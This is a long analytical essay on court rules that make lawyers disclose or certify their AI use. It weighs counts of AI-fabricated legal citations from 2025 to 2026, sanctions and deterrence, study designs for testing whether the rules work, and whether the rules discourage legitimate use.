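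A court with electronic filing could cheaply test whether signed certificates change how carefully people check. It could show a randomly chosen half of its filers a screen with the certificate and the steps for checking, require only the ordinary signature from the other half, and then look up every citation in both groups' filings.

### Detection and penalties

A certificate gives a careless person a reason to check only if signing a false one is likely to get them in trouble. Its deterrent effect therefore depends on how often opponents and judges look for fake cases, since the certificate itself doesn't reveal them.

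Opposing lawyers do not always find many of the errors in a filing, even when they have good reason to look. In a dispute between IBSpot.com and Lifetime Well, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania noticed several misused authorities and inaccurate quotations in IBSpot.com's motion. The judge waited to issue an order to see whether Lifetime Well would also cite false authorities. Its lawyers did not, but they pointed out only one nonexistent quotation.

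A rough calculation shows how detection, fines and the quality of the tool interact. Suppose a filing has 20 citations, nobody checks them, and courts catch half of the filings that contain an invented case. Liu and colleagues measured the first two rates below for GPT-5.1 and the best GPT-4o release, and the third represents a much better tool.

| Share of citations the tool invents | Chance of at least one in the filing | Expected cost of a $5,000 fine | Expected cost of a $50,000 fine |
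|---|---|---|---|
| 6.57% | 74% | $1,860 | $18,600 |
| 1.23% | 22% | $550 | $5,500 |
| 0.02% | 0.4% | $10 | $100 |

If checking takes two hours and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, it costs $600. A $5,000 fine makes checking worthwhile with the worst tool but not quite with the second. With the best tool, even $50,000 is not enough. Fines will therefore encourage less checking as invented cases become rarer. That matters little for invented cases, since there will be fewer of them, but an unchecked filing may also misstate real cases, and courts probably catch those errors less often.

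Few lawyers make this calculation, and many would fear for their reputation or licence far more than a fine. In 2025, Myers wrote that publicity had affected Jisuh Lee "far beyond any reasonably expected impact of a small fine". He took her quick and apparently frank response as proof, but much of it turned out to be untrue.

Judge Anna Manasco of the Northern District of Alabama also doubted that fines were enough. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, lawyers from the large firm Butler Snow, defending Alabama's former prisons commissioner, filed two motions with citations invented by ChatGPT. In July 2025, Manasco publicly reprimanded three of them, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also made them give her order to their clients, opponents and judges in their other pending cases. She reasoned that if fines and embarrassment worked, there would not be so many earlier cases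 to cite.

That inference is weaker than it sounds, because nobody knows how many cases there would have been without the fines, and far more lawyers were using AI in 2025 than in 2023. Her penalty has one clear advantage over a fine, which is that it makes detection more likely by alerting the people best placed to check the same lawyers' other filings.

Penalties have since become harsher. The judge in *Couvrette* imposed a $15,500 sanction and dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for good. In Ontario, a suspended lawyer who used AI to fight his suspension had to pay the Law Society $31,150, above the previous Canadian record of $17,550. Macintosh Zheng counted 87 Canadian sanction decisions in 2025 and 74 in the first half of 2026, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026). He expects the problem to get worse even with larger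 penalties.

Some lawyers have continued to misuse AI after a direct warning. In *Flycatcher v. Affable*, a New York trademark case, Judge Failla found that the defendant's lawyer was "not dissuaded by court orders or the threat of sanctions", according to National Law Review. She entered judgment against his client. The lawyer in the Mississippi case told the judge she had not known that AI could invent cases, although a Louisiana bankruptcy court had caught her doing something similar earlier that year. Her firm's policy already required lawyers to verify their research.

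These cases are the strongest support for the boilerplate argument, since a certificate is a much gentler reminder than a judge's order. But they may be unusual, because lawyers who are caught once and then start checking do not make the news. A better measure would be the share of sanctioned lawyers who file fake citations again within a year. A researcher could estimate this from public rulings, many of which name the lawyers, but no such figure seems to exist.

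Self-represented litigants usually face lighter penalties than lawyers. In most of the New York federal cases from summer and autumn 2025 that Ropes & Gray summarise, judges only warned them about invented citations. They have no law licence to lose, and many could not pay a large fine.

*Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (Nagin, 2013) reviewed research on crime and concluded that the likelihood of getting caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. This suggests that courts could get more deterrence without harsher penalties if they returned every filing that lacked a certificate all filers must sign. A clerk can see that the certificate is missing without knowing anything about AI, and can return the document the same day, so this small consequence would be nearly certain. Had Ontario's court staff done that with the factums in *Ko* and *Kapahi*, both lawyers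 would at least have had to read the certificate before a judge read their cases.

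## Have fabricated filings fallen, and can a rule take the credit?

Courts flagged fewer AI-fabricated filings in each quarter of 2026 than in the one before, but still more than in an average quarter of 2025. Better AI tools are the most likely explanation for the fall. Nobody has shown that disclosure or certification rules contributed to it, and the available counts could not show this because they include only the fabricated filings that judges notice and write about.

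### What the main database counts

Most published figures come from a list kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches at HEC Paris and Sciences Po. He started it in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were really a problem for courts. A case qualifies if a court or tribunal discusses AI use more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation alone is not enough. He makes exceptions for some decisions that mention suspected AI use without confirming it. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, for example, the court did not establish whether the brief contained hallucinations, but Charlotin's citation checker found at least two.

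The list of flagged cases covers false quotations, misdescribed authorities and made-up exhibits as well as invented precedents. Many of these cases ended without a penalty. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list on October 12, 2026 and found 587 US entries involving lawyers. Only 116 of them recorded a professional sanction. Other entries record a warning or an order to explain the citations.

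Charlotin dates each entry by the court's decision, which can come months after the filing, as it did in *Mata*. So a decision from August 2026 may concern a brief written in April with a model released the previous winter.

About 68% of the entries on October 12 came from the United States. Charlotin's US coverage is particularly strong because court information is easier to get there, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), so this share does not show that Americans file more fake citations than anyone else. Coverage also differs within the United States. UNC Law Library reports that at the start of June the database held about 720 federal and 340 state cases, while Lexis had put a warning label on 673 federal and 216 state decisions and Westlaw on 645 and 152. The three sources are within about 10% of one another for federal courts, but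 Westlaw had labelled fewer than half as many state decisions as Charlotin had found. Federal courts are therefore the better starting point for comparing courts.

### The fall during 2026

By November 23 the database held 2,334 cases, 1,390 of them from 2026. Robert gives the quarterly figures, from which the daily averages follow.

| Quarter of 2026 | Flagged cases | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
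| First | 462 | 5.1 |
| Second | 435 | 4.8 |
| Third | 376 | 4.1 |
| Fourth, to November 23 | 117 | 2.2 |

The third quarter of 2026 had 19% fewer flagged cases than the first, but it was still well above the 2025 average. The other 944 cases cover all the years before 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025, about 90% of it from that year, which leaves about 70 older cases. Even if all the pre-2026 cases Charlotin has added since then date from 2025, that year averaged only about 220 a quarter, and the third quarter of 2026 was about 70% higher. The gap with the end of 2025 may be smaller, because Charlotin was adding two or three cases a day in September 2025 and five or six by December.

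Counts for recent quarters will rise, because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions. The total for years before 2026 has grown by about a third since Bloomberg Government's article. In a snapshot from late January 2026, the entries dated January 10 to 23 averaged 3.4 a day, whereas the first quarter as a whole now averages 5.1. A real increase later in the quarter could explain some of that gap, but late additions probably explain much of it.

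The fall between the first and third quarters is probably real, though smaller than it looks. Charlotin would have to find another 86 cases, or 23% more, for the third quarter to match the first, which is possible but doesn't look likely. Demir's October copy of the database contained 1,264 cases from 2026, a few of them presumably from October itself. By November 23 the first three quarters had 1,273, so they had gained at least nine cases in about six weeks, and probably a few dozen. The fourth-quarter figure is too recent to use. At the present pace the quarter would end with about 200 cases, but it also has the most decisions still to be found.

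The growth rate of Charlotin's database provides a rough check, since it doesn't depend on when the courts decided the cases. The database grew from 1,455 cases on May 17 to 2,184 on October 10, or about five a day. From then until November 23 it grew by 3.4 a day. That also suggests a fall, although the rate depends on how much time one man, Charlotin, spends looking for cases. Even before his busiest quarter, he told Bloomberg Government that keeping up the list was "really starting to feel a bit too much".

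Even Charlotin could not tell at the time that cases had peaked. In early April, just after the quarter that now has the highest total, he said the rate was still increasing and that ten cases had recently come from ten courts on one day, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). Anyone using this database to judge a new rule should wait until at least six months after the period they are studying.

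Liu and colleagues wrote in June that filings with hallucinated citations were growing steadily and that the problem was not yet correcting itself. Their chart shows a cumulative total, which would have kept rising through the third quarter of 2026 even as the number of new cases fell.

### Britain and Canada

Trackers for single countries have not shown the same fall. Matthew Lee's list of British incidents had 76 entries in early September (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and reached 100 on October 28. It grew by about three entries a week over that period, compared with fewer than one a week between February 2025, when he knew of only two or three cases, and early September. Lee writes that he had expected the technology to improve enough by now to make the problem minor, and that he was wrong.

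But Lee's figures are weak evidence of a British surge. They are dated by when he added each entry, not when the tribunal made its decision, and a good week of searching can produce a dozen. He also includes suspected and disputed incidents, and warns that his entries may not all be separate judgments. British judges may simply have learned to look for the problem later than American judges did.

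Canadian courts and tribunals had flagged fictitious citations in 186 decisions by early July 2026, up from just over 111 in a count published in March, according to Macintosh Zheng. By then, Ontario's certificate requirement had been in force for more than a year and the Federal Court's disclosure rule for more than two. The increase doesn't show that the rules failed, because more Canadians were using AI and the figures don't separate courts with rules from those without them.

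### Who files them

On October 12, self-represented litigants accounted for 885 of the 1,492 flagged US cases (59%) and lawyers for 39%. The split was nearly the same a year earlier. When Pfefferkorn downloaded the US entries in October 2025 for *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, she found 160 cases with self-represented litigants and 114 with lawyers. A rule that applies only to lawyers therefore leaves out most of the known offenders.

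At least 18% of the cases in Lee's British collection involved lawyers or law firms, and he could not clearly assign another 18%. Some of the unassigned ones concern an adviser who prepared documents for a party without a lawyer. Such an adviser usually signs nothing, so a certificate would bind only the client, who may not know how the adviser found the cited cases.

Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, also looked up the 129 firms and government offices behind the 114 lawyers' cases. Half were solo practices, another 40% were firms of two to 25 lawyers, and only two had more than 1,000 lawyers. The filings came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of the cases and from the defence in 31%. The court identified an AI tool in only 34 cases. About half of those involved ChatGPT, six involved Westlaw products and three involved Lexis.

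The study doesn't include the share of all American court filings that small firms produce, or errors that a large firm's staff corrected before filing. The 90% figure therefore can't show that small firms are more careless, though people often read it that way. The finding is still relevant to how a rule should be written. Dame Victoria Sharp's demand in *Ayinde* that heads of firms put checks in place does little for a lawyer who works alone, for whom a certificate at the end of the brief may be the only prompt to check.

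The number of fabrication cases involving lawyers has continued to rise. Vaquill counted four US entries in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October 12. The 2026 count was already 74% above the 2025 total, even though lawyers had more warnings and more rules each year. Rules and publicity therefore did not stop the growth, but they may have slowed it, since lawyers were also using AI much more.

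### From a filing to a flagged case

A fabricated citation has to pass through several stages before it enters a database. The expected number of flagged cases is the product of six quantities:

flagged cases = filings × share using AI × fabrication rate × share left unchecked × chance of detection × chance of a written decision

The fabrication rate here is the share of AI-assisted drafts that contain at least one invented authority. The first four quantities determine how many fabricated filings reach a court, which is the number a rule should reduce. The last two determine how many of those filings the public hears about.

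Filings have increased. *Pro Se Automation* reports that the share of federal civil cases brought by people without lawyers, excluding prisoners, rose to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025 after years at about 11%. The share of sampled federal complaints that the study's detector flagged as using AI grew even faster, from 1.0% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18.0% in early 2026, according to The Decoder.

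Estimates for state courts are higher. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026) found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints it examined from Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that this figure excludes debt collection cases and that San Francisco's was similar. The Stanford researchers used filings from Charlotin's database as known examples of AI text, then estimated how many ordinary complaints resembled those filings more than they resembled complaints from before ChatGPT. They needed a method like this because a detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. Their AI examples came from people careless enough to cite fake cases, so the method may miss careful users whose drafts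 look different.

The share of federal complaints with AI text rose by about 70% between 2025 and early 2026. Flagged cases in the database rose by a similar proportion between an average quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. The match is partly luck, since the first figure covers American complaints and the second covers decisions worldwide. But it suggests that growth in AI use could account for the whole increase in flagged cases, without AI users becoming any more careless.

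Nobody has measured the share of drafts left unchecked or the chance that a fabrication is detected. Detection has probably improved, because opponents now have more reason to look for fabrications. ABA Journal describes *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in which a California appeals court fined the plaintiff's lawyer $10,000 but refused to award legal fees to the other side, which had not alerted the court to the fake citations. Law professors and judges have since noticed stronger criticism of lawyers who miss an opponent's fabrications. Lawyers can also be paid for finding them, as in an Illinois case reported by Bloomberg Government, where a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations.

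The chance that a fake citation leads to a written decision, by contrast, may be falling. In 2023 fake cases were new enough to deserve several pages. A judge who sees one every month may strike the brief in a sentence, ignore the citation, or let the filer withdraw it quietly. None of these responses would meet Charlotin's test of more than a passing reference. Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo, who sits in a busy federal court in Laredo, Texas, complained in July 2025 that she had few resources for finding erroneous AI citations, "let alone surveying the burgeoning caselaw on this subject". If many judges have stopped writing about the problem for that reason, the count would fall even if the number of fabricated filings stayed the same.

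### How a disclosure rule could raise the count

A successful rule can make the figures look worse. The table below uses invented numbers for two courts that each receive 100,000 filings. In the court with a disclosure rule, filers check somewhat more often, and the disclosures help opponents and judges find more of the remaining errors.

| | No rule | Disclosure rule |
|---|---|---|
| Filings | 100,000 | 100,000 |
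| Share using AI | 20% | 20% |
| Share of AI-assisted drafts with a fabrication | 10% | 10% |
| Share of those left unchecked | 50% | 40% |
| **Fabricated filings that reach the court** | **1,000** | **800** |
| Chance of detection | 20% | 35% |
| Chance of a written decision | 50% | 50% |
| **Flagged cases** | **100** | **140** |

The rule has prevented 200 fabricated filings, a fifth of the total, but flagged cases have risen by 40%. That increase doesn't show that the rule failed, because even with a fifth fewer fabrications, flagged cases rise whenever detection improves by more than a quarter.

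This could only happen in a court where people disclose AI use. Four declarations in a year, as in Canada's Federal Court, would hardly change the chance of detection. A certificate could also raise the count, because a judge who might have ignored one bad citation is more likely to write a decision about a false signed statement.

A rule can also lower the count without preventing any fabrications. If parties correct their own errors before anyone else notices, as British Columbia's Property Assessment Appeal Board asks them to, the decision-maker may have no reason to mention those errors in a decision. That would still be a good result, since the tribunal would not be relying on a fake case.

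### Better tools or better rules?

Filings and AI use have probably grown during 2026, and detection has probably improved, all of which would raise the count. Since the count fell, at least one of the fabrication rate, the share left unchecked and the chance of a written decision must have fallen by enough to outweigh those increases.

Charlotin largely attributes the decline to better models and tools, which fabricate less often. He told Robert that hallucinations are "mostly a technical issue", and he also thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. The newest models in the Thai statute test invented almost nothing, which supports him on this. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 invented more citations than a GPT-4o release from the year before, which is harder to reconcile with his explanation because free users had GPT-5.1 in late 2025. But courts would have decided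 many cases about those users' filings in early 2026, when the count peaked. The fall since then would make sense if people have moved to better models, though nobody seems to have tested the 2026 free defaults in the same way.

Errors may also have shifted from invented cases to subtler mistakes, which is consistent with the Fifth Circuit's observation and Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026). If a tool stopped inventing cases but still misstated real ones, the number of flagged cases would fall by more than the number of unreliable filings.

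The timing of the rules poorly matches the fall in flagged cases. Courts adopted dozens of rules between 2023 and 2025, while flagged cases were rising. Florida's statewide representation took effect on June 15, 2026, too late to have affected most of the filings behind third-quarter decisions, and the count had already fallen in the second quarter. The Tenth Circuit's certificate is not yet in force. Some rules started at about the right time, including Judge Broderick's in October 2025 and the Eastern District of Texas's revised one that December, but they cover few courts. If the courts with new rules produced 10% of flagged cases and the rules prevented half of the fabrications there, the worldwide count would have fallen by 5%, but it fell by 19%.

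Penalties have also risen, and fear of them would affect every court at once, as would publicity. Both effects are hard to separate from the effect of better software, which also reached every court at roughly the same time.

Charlotin's database is detailed enough to test these explanations against one another. It records the court, date, type of party, kind of error and outcome for each entry. If better tools caused the fall, invented cases should have fallen faster than misdescribed ones, and courts without rules should have seen the same decline as courts with them. If tired judges caused it, cases ending in only a warning should have fallen while those ending in heavy sanctions held steady. If the rules caused it, the fall should appear mainly in the courts that adopted them, and only after the rules took effect. A week's work on the data could make a useful start, but nobody appears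 to have published such an analysis.

No study seems to have compared fabricated filings in courts with and without AI rules. A June 2026 article in National Law Review claims that fragmented rules have done little to stop fake citations, but it doesn't test the claim. Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* argues that the courts' uneven response has failed to deter anyone. It also says that nobody collects the data needed to respond properly, and without that data it is hard to know that the response has failed.

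The article proposes that Congress require the Administrative Office of the US Courts to report every AI-related sanction and fee award. This is still a good idea, because the data would no longer depend on one researcher's spare time. But the reports would omit warnings, which are the usual response to self-represented litigants, and any fabrications that nobody caught.

### How big a study would have to be

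If a researcher counts the flagged cases in two groups of judges with equal caseloads, one group with a rule and one without, the counts will differ by chance even if the rule does nothing. Small counts can differ by a large percentage, so the study has to be large enough for a real effect to be distinguishable from chance.

Let *A* be the number of flagged cases expected without the rule and *B* the number expected with it. If the cases occur independently, the logarithm of the ratio of the two counts has a standard error of about √(1/*A* + 1/*B*). Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, known as 80% power, and accept a 5% chance of finding an effect when there is none. To meet both standards, the logarithm of the true ratio must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero.

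If the rule halves the number of flagged cases, *B* is half of *A* and the logarithm of the ratio is 0.693. The requirement becomes 0.693 = 2.8 × √(3/*A*), so *A* is about 49 and *B* about 24. A study less than half that size, with 20 expected cases in one group and 10 in the other, would fail to detect a true halving more than half the time, and people would probably report that the rule made no difference.

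Estimating how many judges would produce 49 flagged cases requires a rate per judge. Federal courts had more than 225 flagged cases in the first quarter of 2026, according to UIC Law Library, or about 900 a year. Assuming about 680 trial judges, roughly the number of federal district judgeships Congress has authorised, that is 1.3 flagged cases per judge per year. This is a little too high for a trial judge, because some of the 900 come from appeals and bankruptcy courts and because the calculation leaves out the magistrate judges who handle many of these disputes.

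| True effect of the rule | Expected cases without it | Expected cases with it | Judge-years needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down by a quarter | 221 | 166 | 167 |
| Down by half | 49 | 24 | 37 |
| Down by three-quarters | 20 | 5 | 15 |

A judge-year is one judge's caseload for one year, so 37 judge-years could mean 37 judges for one year or about 19 for two. Detecting a halving would take 74 judge-years in total, 37 in each group. *Pro Se Automation* covers 4.6 million lawsuits over nearly 22 years, or about 210,000 a year. Since there is roughly one flagged case for every 230 lawsuits, each group would need about 11,400 lawsuits.

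The study needs more data as fabricated filings become rarer. If federal cases have fallen in line with Charlotin's worldwide total, it would need about 45 judge-years in each group at the third quarter's rate, and about 86 at the fourth quarter's rate so far. A court that wants to know whether its rule works should therefore start measuring soon.

Flagged cases also come in clusters, so the study would need more judges. Pfefferkorn found a family-court lawyer whom judges had called out in four cases within 30 days, and a judge who has been fooled once will probably check more carefully afterwards. If clustering doubled the random variation in the counts, the study would need twice as many judges.

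### Comparisons that courts have already created

Ontario's certificate took effect on December 1, 2024, and there are very few earlier decisions to compare with later ones. Macintosh Zheng's 87 sanction decisions from 2025 and 74 from the first half of 2026 make up most of the 186 decisions flagged in Canada by early July. If all the sanction decisions are among the 186, Canadian courts and tribunals flagged at most 25 before 2025, and Ontario's share would be smaller still. A simple before-and-after comparison would make the certificate appear responsible for a large increase caused by the growth of ChatGPT.

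Comparing Ontario with Alberta or British Columbia over the same period would account for that growth if AI use rose equally in each province. The comparison would also require courts in each province to be equally likely to publish a decision about a fake case. But Justice Myers's rulings in *Ko v. Li* drew so much attention that lawyers and judges in Ontario may have started looking harder for fake cases than those elsewhere.

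Ontario's extension of the certificate to quotations in September 2026 allows a better test. If the extension works, false quotations in Ontario factums should fall relative to invented cases in the same factums. Judges, software and filers would be the same for both kinds of error, which would rule out most other explanations. The remaining one is that a newer model might improve at quotations and case names at different rates. Filings in other provinces could show whether that had happened.

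This design needs many cases because it compares two kinds of error before and after the change, and each of the four counts adds random variation. To detect a halving of false quotations, a researcher would need about 82 expected cases in each of three groups and 41 in the fourth, or 287 altogether. By July, only 186 decisions had been flagged in all of Canada. Collecting enough published rulings would take several years, and Ontario will probably have changed its rule again by then.

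New South Wales is a worse candidate. Its practice note restricts evidence as well as submissions, so a difference from other states could come from either restriction. Queensland and Victoria make poor comparisons because they changed their rules within about 15 months of the note taking effect. Many of the fake citations in Sydney appear in federal courts and tribunals, where the note does not apply, as in *Valu*. Removing those cases would leave a researcher with very few.

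Some American state courts with AI rules could be compared with neighbouring courts without them, but there are too few cases of fabricated filings. When Denning described North Carolina's approach in *Artificial Intelligence, Local Orders, and the Courts*, Cabarrus County was the only trial court district in the state that had adopted an order on AI. The neighbouring counties have the same state law and presumably similar lawyers. But Charlotin had found only about 340 cases in all the country's state courts in three years, so a single county might have one or none.

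For a few months, Florida allowed a more promising comparison, between the two circuits that required AI users to disclose and certify, Miami-Dade and Broward, and the rest of the state. Esquire Solutions notes that these are Florida's two largest circuits. Miami-Dade's 80 judges account for about 33 judge-years over the five months of its rule, which would be nearly enough for a useful comparison if state judges flagged fake cases as often as federal judges do. But state judges seem to flag them less often, or at least publish fewer decisions about them, and filers needed some weeks to learn of the rule. Filers in the rest of Florida have also had to certify their citations since June, so the comparison can't be extended.

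Federal districts have enough cases to compare and the best records, but neighbouring districts often have AI rules of their own. In Texas, the Northern District has its disclosure rule, the Eastern District has an AI rule, and the Southern District issued a standing order in May 2025 that warns people to check AI output. Comparing the Northern and Southern Districts would test disclosure against a warning, which would be useful but would not show what happens without a rule.

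Comparing judges within the same district is better. Federal courts generally assign new cases to judges at random, so a judge with a standing order should receive about the same mix of lawyers and litigants as a colleague without one. One judge would need 37 years to accumulate the required number of cases, so the comparison has to pool many judges. Ropes & Gray's *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI* tags 145 items as requiring disclosure or verification. Some are court-wide rules or orders in a single case, but the rest should include at least 19 individual judges who require a certificate. Following them and 19 colleagues who don't for two years would provide enough cases.

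Comparing judges who have AI orders with judges who don't would still leave two problems. First, judges who write these orders probably care more about fake citations than their colleagues do, so they may catch more and write about more of them, which would make their orders look useless or harmful. Comparing each judge's own record before and after the order would help, but a judge may well have issued it because of a recent run of fake cases, after which the number would have fallen anyway. Second, many firms now use a blanket certification in every court. If it makes them check more carefully, judges without orders benefit too, and the comparison understates the orders' effect.

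A researcher could avoid the first problem by taking a random sample of briefs from both groups of judges and looking up every citation with the same method, instead of relying on flagged cases. Invented cases would then be equally likely to be detected in both groups, whether or not anyone had written a decision about them. If 2% of briefs contained an invented case without the rule and 1% with it, the study would need about 2,300 briefs from each group to detect that difference. The 2% is a guess, and the researcher would have to replace it with an estimate from a small pilot sample. The same sample of briefs could also reveal false quotations and misstated holdings, which the counts of flagged cases probably miss most often.

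## Do the rules discourage legitimate use of AI?

Rules on disclosing and certifying AI use probably discourage some people who would have used it carefully, but the effect on lawyers looks small. Lawyers' use of AI has grown quickly since courts began writing these rules, and most people who fall under a disclosure rule seem to use AI without declaring it. People without lawyers lose more if they are discouraged, because a chatbot may be the only help they can get.

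### The case against the orders

In *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (*Judicature*, 2023), Maura Grossman, Paul Grimm and Daniel Brown objected to the standing orders within months of the first one. Grossman and Brown are computer science professors in Canada, and Grimm is a retired US federal judge. They point out that Rule 11 already covers court papers and that a similar rule, 26(g), covers the requests and responses that parties exchange before trial. Lawyers also have professional duties of competence, candour and confidentiality. They doubt that one judge's order will deter a lawyer who isn't deterred by the penalties for breaching all of these.

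Many of the orders make filers disclose that they used AI, and all of them create new ways to get the paperwork wrong. Critics claim that the orders scare lawyers away from AI. This is hard to reconcile with their other main argument, that the orders add nothing, because an order that added nothing shouldn't scare anyone.

Some orders also protect interests that Rule 11 doesn't. In June 2023 Judge Stephen Vaden of the US Court of International Trade told filers to identify any passages that AI had helped draft and to certify that using the program had not revealed confidential business information to anyone unauthorised. Lawyers already had a duty to keep their own clients' secrets, but a company whose secrets are in the other side's files would struggle to find out if someone had pasted them into a chatbot.

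In Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*, an article from early 2024, Grossman gave two examples of requirements that might discourage lawyers from using AI. One is from Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of California, who requires lead trial counsel to verify AI-generated content personally. Grossman said that in a big case, the lead lawyer doesn't usually check the citations in every motion. If the check takes two hours, and the lead lawyer's time is worth $1,200 an hour and a junior's $300, the check costs $2,400 instead of $600. AI then has to save more than $1,800 of other work to be worth using, which it may not do on a short motion. However, the requirement would have been useful in *Mata*, where LoDuca signed Schwartz's research without opening the cases.

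Her second example was the instruction from Judges Martínez-Olguín and Kang to keep the prompts used to generate AI content. Grossman expected that lawyers who had to save every prompt would conclude, "Just don't use it."

Grimm was more worried about conflicting orders, which make mistakes likely for lawyers who practise in several courts. At the time, only about 2% of more than 1,600 federal trial judges had issued an order on AI. But a lawyer with ten cases before randomly chosen judges would have had about an 18% chance of facing at least one such order.

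Judges in the same court can issue conflicting orders. In the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, Judge Michael Baylson's 2023 order required filers to disclose AI used "in any way" and to certify every citation. Magistrate Judge José Arteaga's order of May 2025, which the Civil Justice Council quotes, covers only generative AI but requires filers to say precisely which portions it produced, which tool they used and how they used it. A disclosure that satisfies Baylson's order could therefore violate Arteaga's.

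Grossman, Grimm and Brown would prefer court-wide rules, adopted after public comment, or simple warnings. Florida's statewide rule addresses much of their complaint about inconsistency. Some court systems don't require disclosure, including Illinois, in its statewide policy, and New York, which in an October 2026 guide instead tells lawyers to verify everything, according to The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026).

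Kang told Law360 that lawyers who had cited fake cases kept saying they hadn't known AI could invent them, so he saw his order as a way to educate people. He also hoped it would show the public that courts were paying attention. Judge Gene Pratter of Pennsylvania wanted to remind lawyers to put "their own skin in the game". A warning could achieve most of this without making anyone admit to using AI. But flagged US cases involving lawyers have risen every year since Grossman predicted that fake citations would go away as lawyers learned the technology's limits.

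### Which products a rule covers

Lawyers who can't tell whether a rule applies to their software may avoid the software to be safe. Grossman, Grimm and Brown asked in 2023 whether someone who edited a brief with Grammarly had to disclose that. Grammarly was already advertising its product as a "generative AI writing assistant", so even an order limited to generative AI might have required disclosure.

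The table applies three rules to common products. The answers follow the wording of each rule, and a judge might read it more generously.

| Product | Judge Baylson: any AI used to prepare the filing | Judge Fuentes: generative AI used for research or drafting | Federal Court of Canada: content that AI generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar correction | Yes, if the checker uses AI | Probably not | No |
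| A writing assistant that rewrites paragraphs | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its wording goes into the document |
| Automatic transcription | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Ranked search results in Westlaw or Lexis | Yes, if AI ranks them | No | No |
| An AI-written summary of cases in Westlaw or Lexis | Yes | Yes | Probably, although Justice Diner's video exempted research software |

Baylson's wording would cover almost every modern filing. The other two rules are clearer about grammar and transcription because they depend on what the software did rather than whether it contains AI. The Civil Justice Council's interim report made a similar distinction in England. It set aside "administrative uses", such as correcting grammar, transcribing speech, formatting documents and making them accessible to people with disabilities, because these don't generate substantive content.

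The council's final report did not recommend making parties apply for permission to use AI on their submissions (Carolino, 2026, *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*). Having to apply would probably discourage use more than having to make a declaration, because a party would have to pay for the application before knowing whether the tool would save any time.

Legal databases are the hardest products to classify. According to the 2023 article, there was no reason to report AI features that help people search databases, because they carried no risk of fake citations. That was reasonable for search, but the same databases now write answers too. Pfefferkorn found that Westlaw and Lexis products were involved in some of the lawyers' cases. A more recent entry in Charlotin's database, *Gharavi v. Google*, lists Bloomberg Law as the AI tool. A declaration in that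 case cited a Wisconsin criminal case that did not exist. In January 2026 the court attributed the false citation to reliance on Bloomberg Law, found no recklessness or bad faith, and refused to impose sanctions.

A disclosure rule that exempted legal databases would not have covered filings like these. Without the exemption, the rule covers many ordinary lawyers. Among Texas lawyers who use AI, 30% use Westlaw's tools or CoCounsel, an assistant from the same publisher, according to State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026). A general citation certificate avoids both problems.

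### Prompts and protected work

American law generally lets a party withhold the notes and drafts it made for a lawsuit, which lawyers call work product. Grossman, Grimm and Brown ask when reporting AI use begins to reveal a lawyer's strategy. Naming the tool reveals almost nothing, and marking the passages it drafted reveals only a little more. But disclosing prompts can reveal strategy, because a lawyer who asks a chatbot for the best reply to a damaging email shows which email worries them.

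An order to keep prompts preserves them for the other side to request, but whether the other side can get them is still unsettled. Sookman (2026) collected several rulings from early 2026 in a speech to the advisory board of JusticeNet, a Canadian network of lawyers who charge reduced fees. In *United States v. Heppner*, a New York federal court held that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covered documents that the defendant had made with Claude. Courts in Michigan and Colorado let self-represented litigants claim work-product protection for their AI use. State Bar of Wisconsin's *AI Work Product Protection for Unrepresented Individuals, Not for Lawyers* reads the first two of these rulings as protecting, "at most, the self-represented". But *Heppner* concerned a defendant's own use of Claude, so it does not settle whether a lawyer's prompts are protected.

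The courts also disagree about whether people lose legal protection for what they type into a public chatbot. The Colorado court accepted that chatbot companies collect users' data but held that this did not automatically waive protection. In *Munir*, the UK's Upper Tribunal said that uploading confidential documents to an open tool such as ChatGPT puts them in the public domain and waives privilege. It distinguished closed tools such as Microsoft Copilot. A British solicitor who had to name ChatGPT in a declaration would therefore give an opponent a reason to ask what they had uploaded, although the confidentiality problem would exist without the declaration.

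Courts can avoid most of this by asking for prompts only after something has gone wrong, as the Tenth Circuit did in *Moore*. Careful lawyers then never have to show their prompts to anyone, though some will still keep them as a precaution.

### Have lawyers avoided AI?

Surveys show no sign that lawyers as a group have cut back on AI. The State Bar of Texas found that AI use among the state's lawyers rose from 30% in 2024 to 62% in 2026. Texas had the first standing order and now has several court-wide rules, so a strong deterrent effect should be visible there. Nationally, 83% of more than 700 lawyers surveyed said they used AI at work, according to Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026).

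These figures include emails and contracts that no judge will see. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) reports double-digit growth in using AI to prepare court filings. It also reports that the share of law-firm lawyers who use AI at least three times a week rose from 27% in 2025 to 47% in 2026. The growth in AI use for filings is the best evidence against a large deterrent effect, because the rules cover that work.

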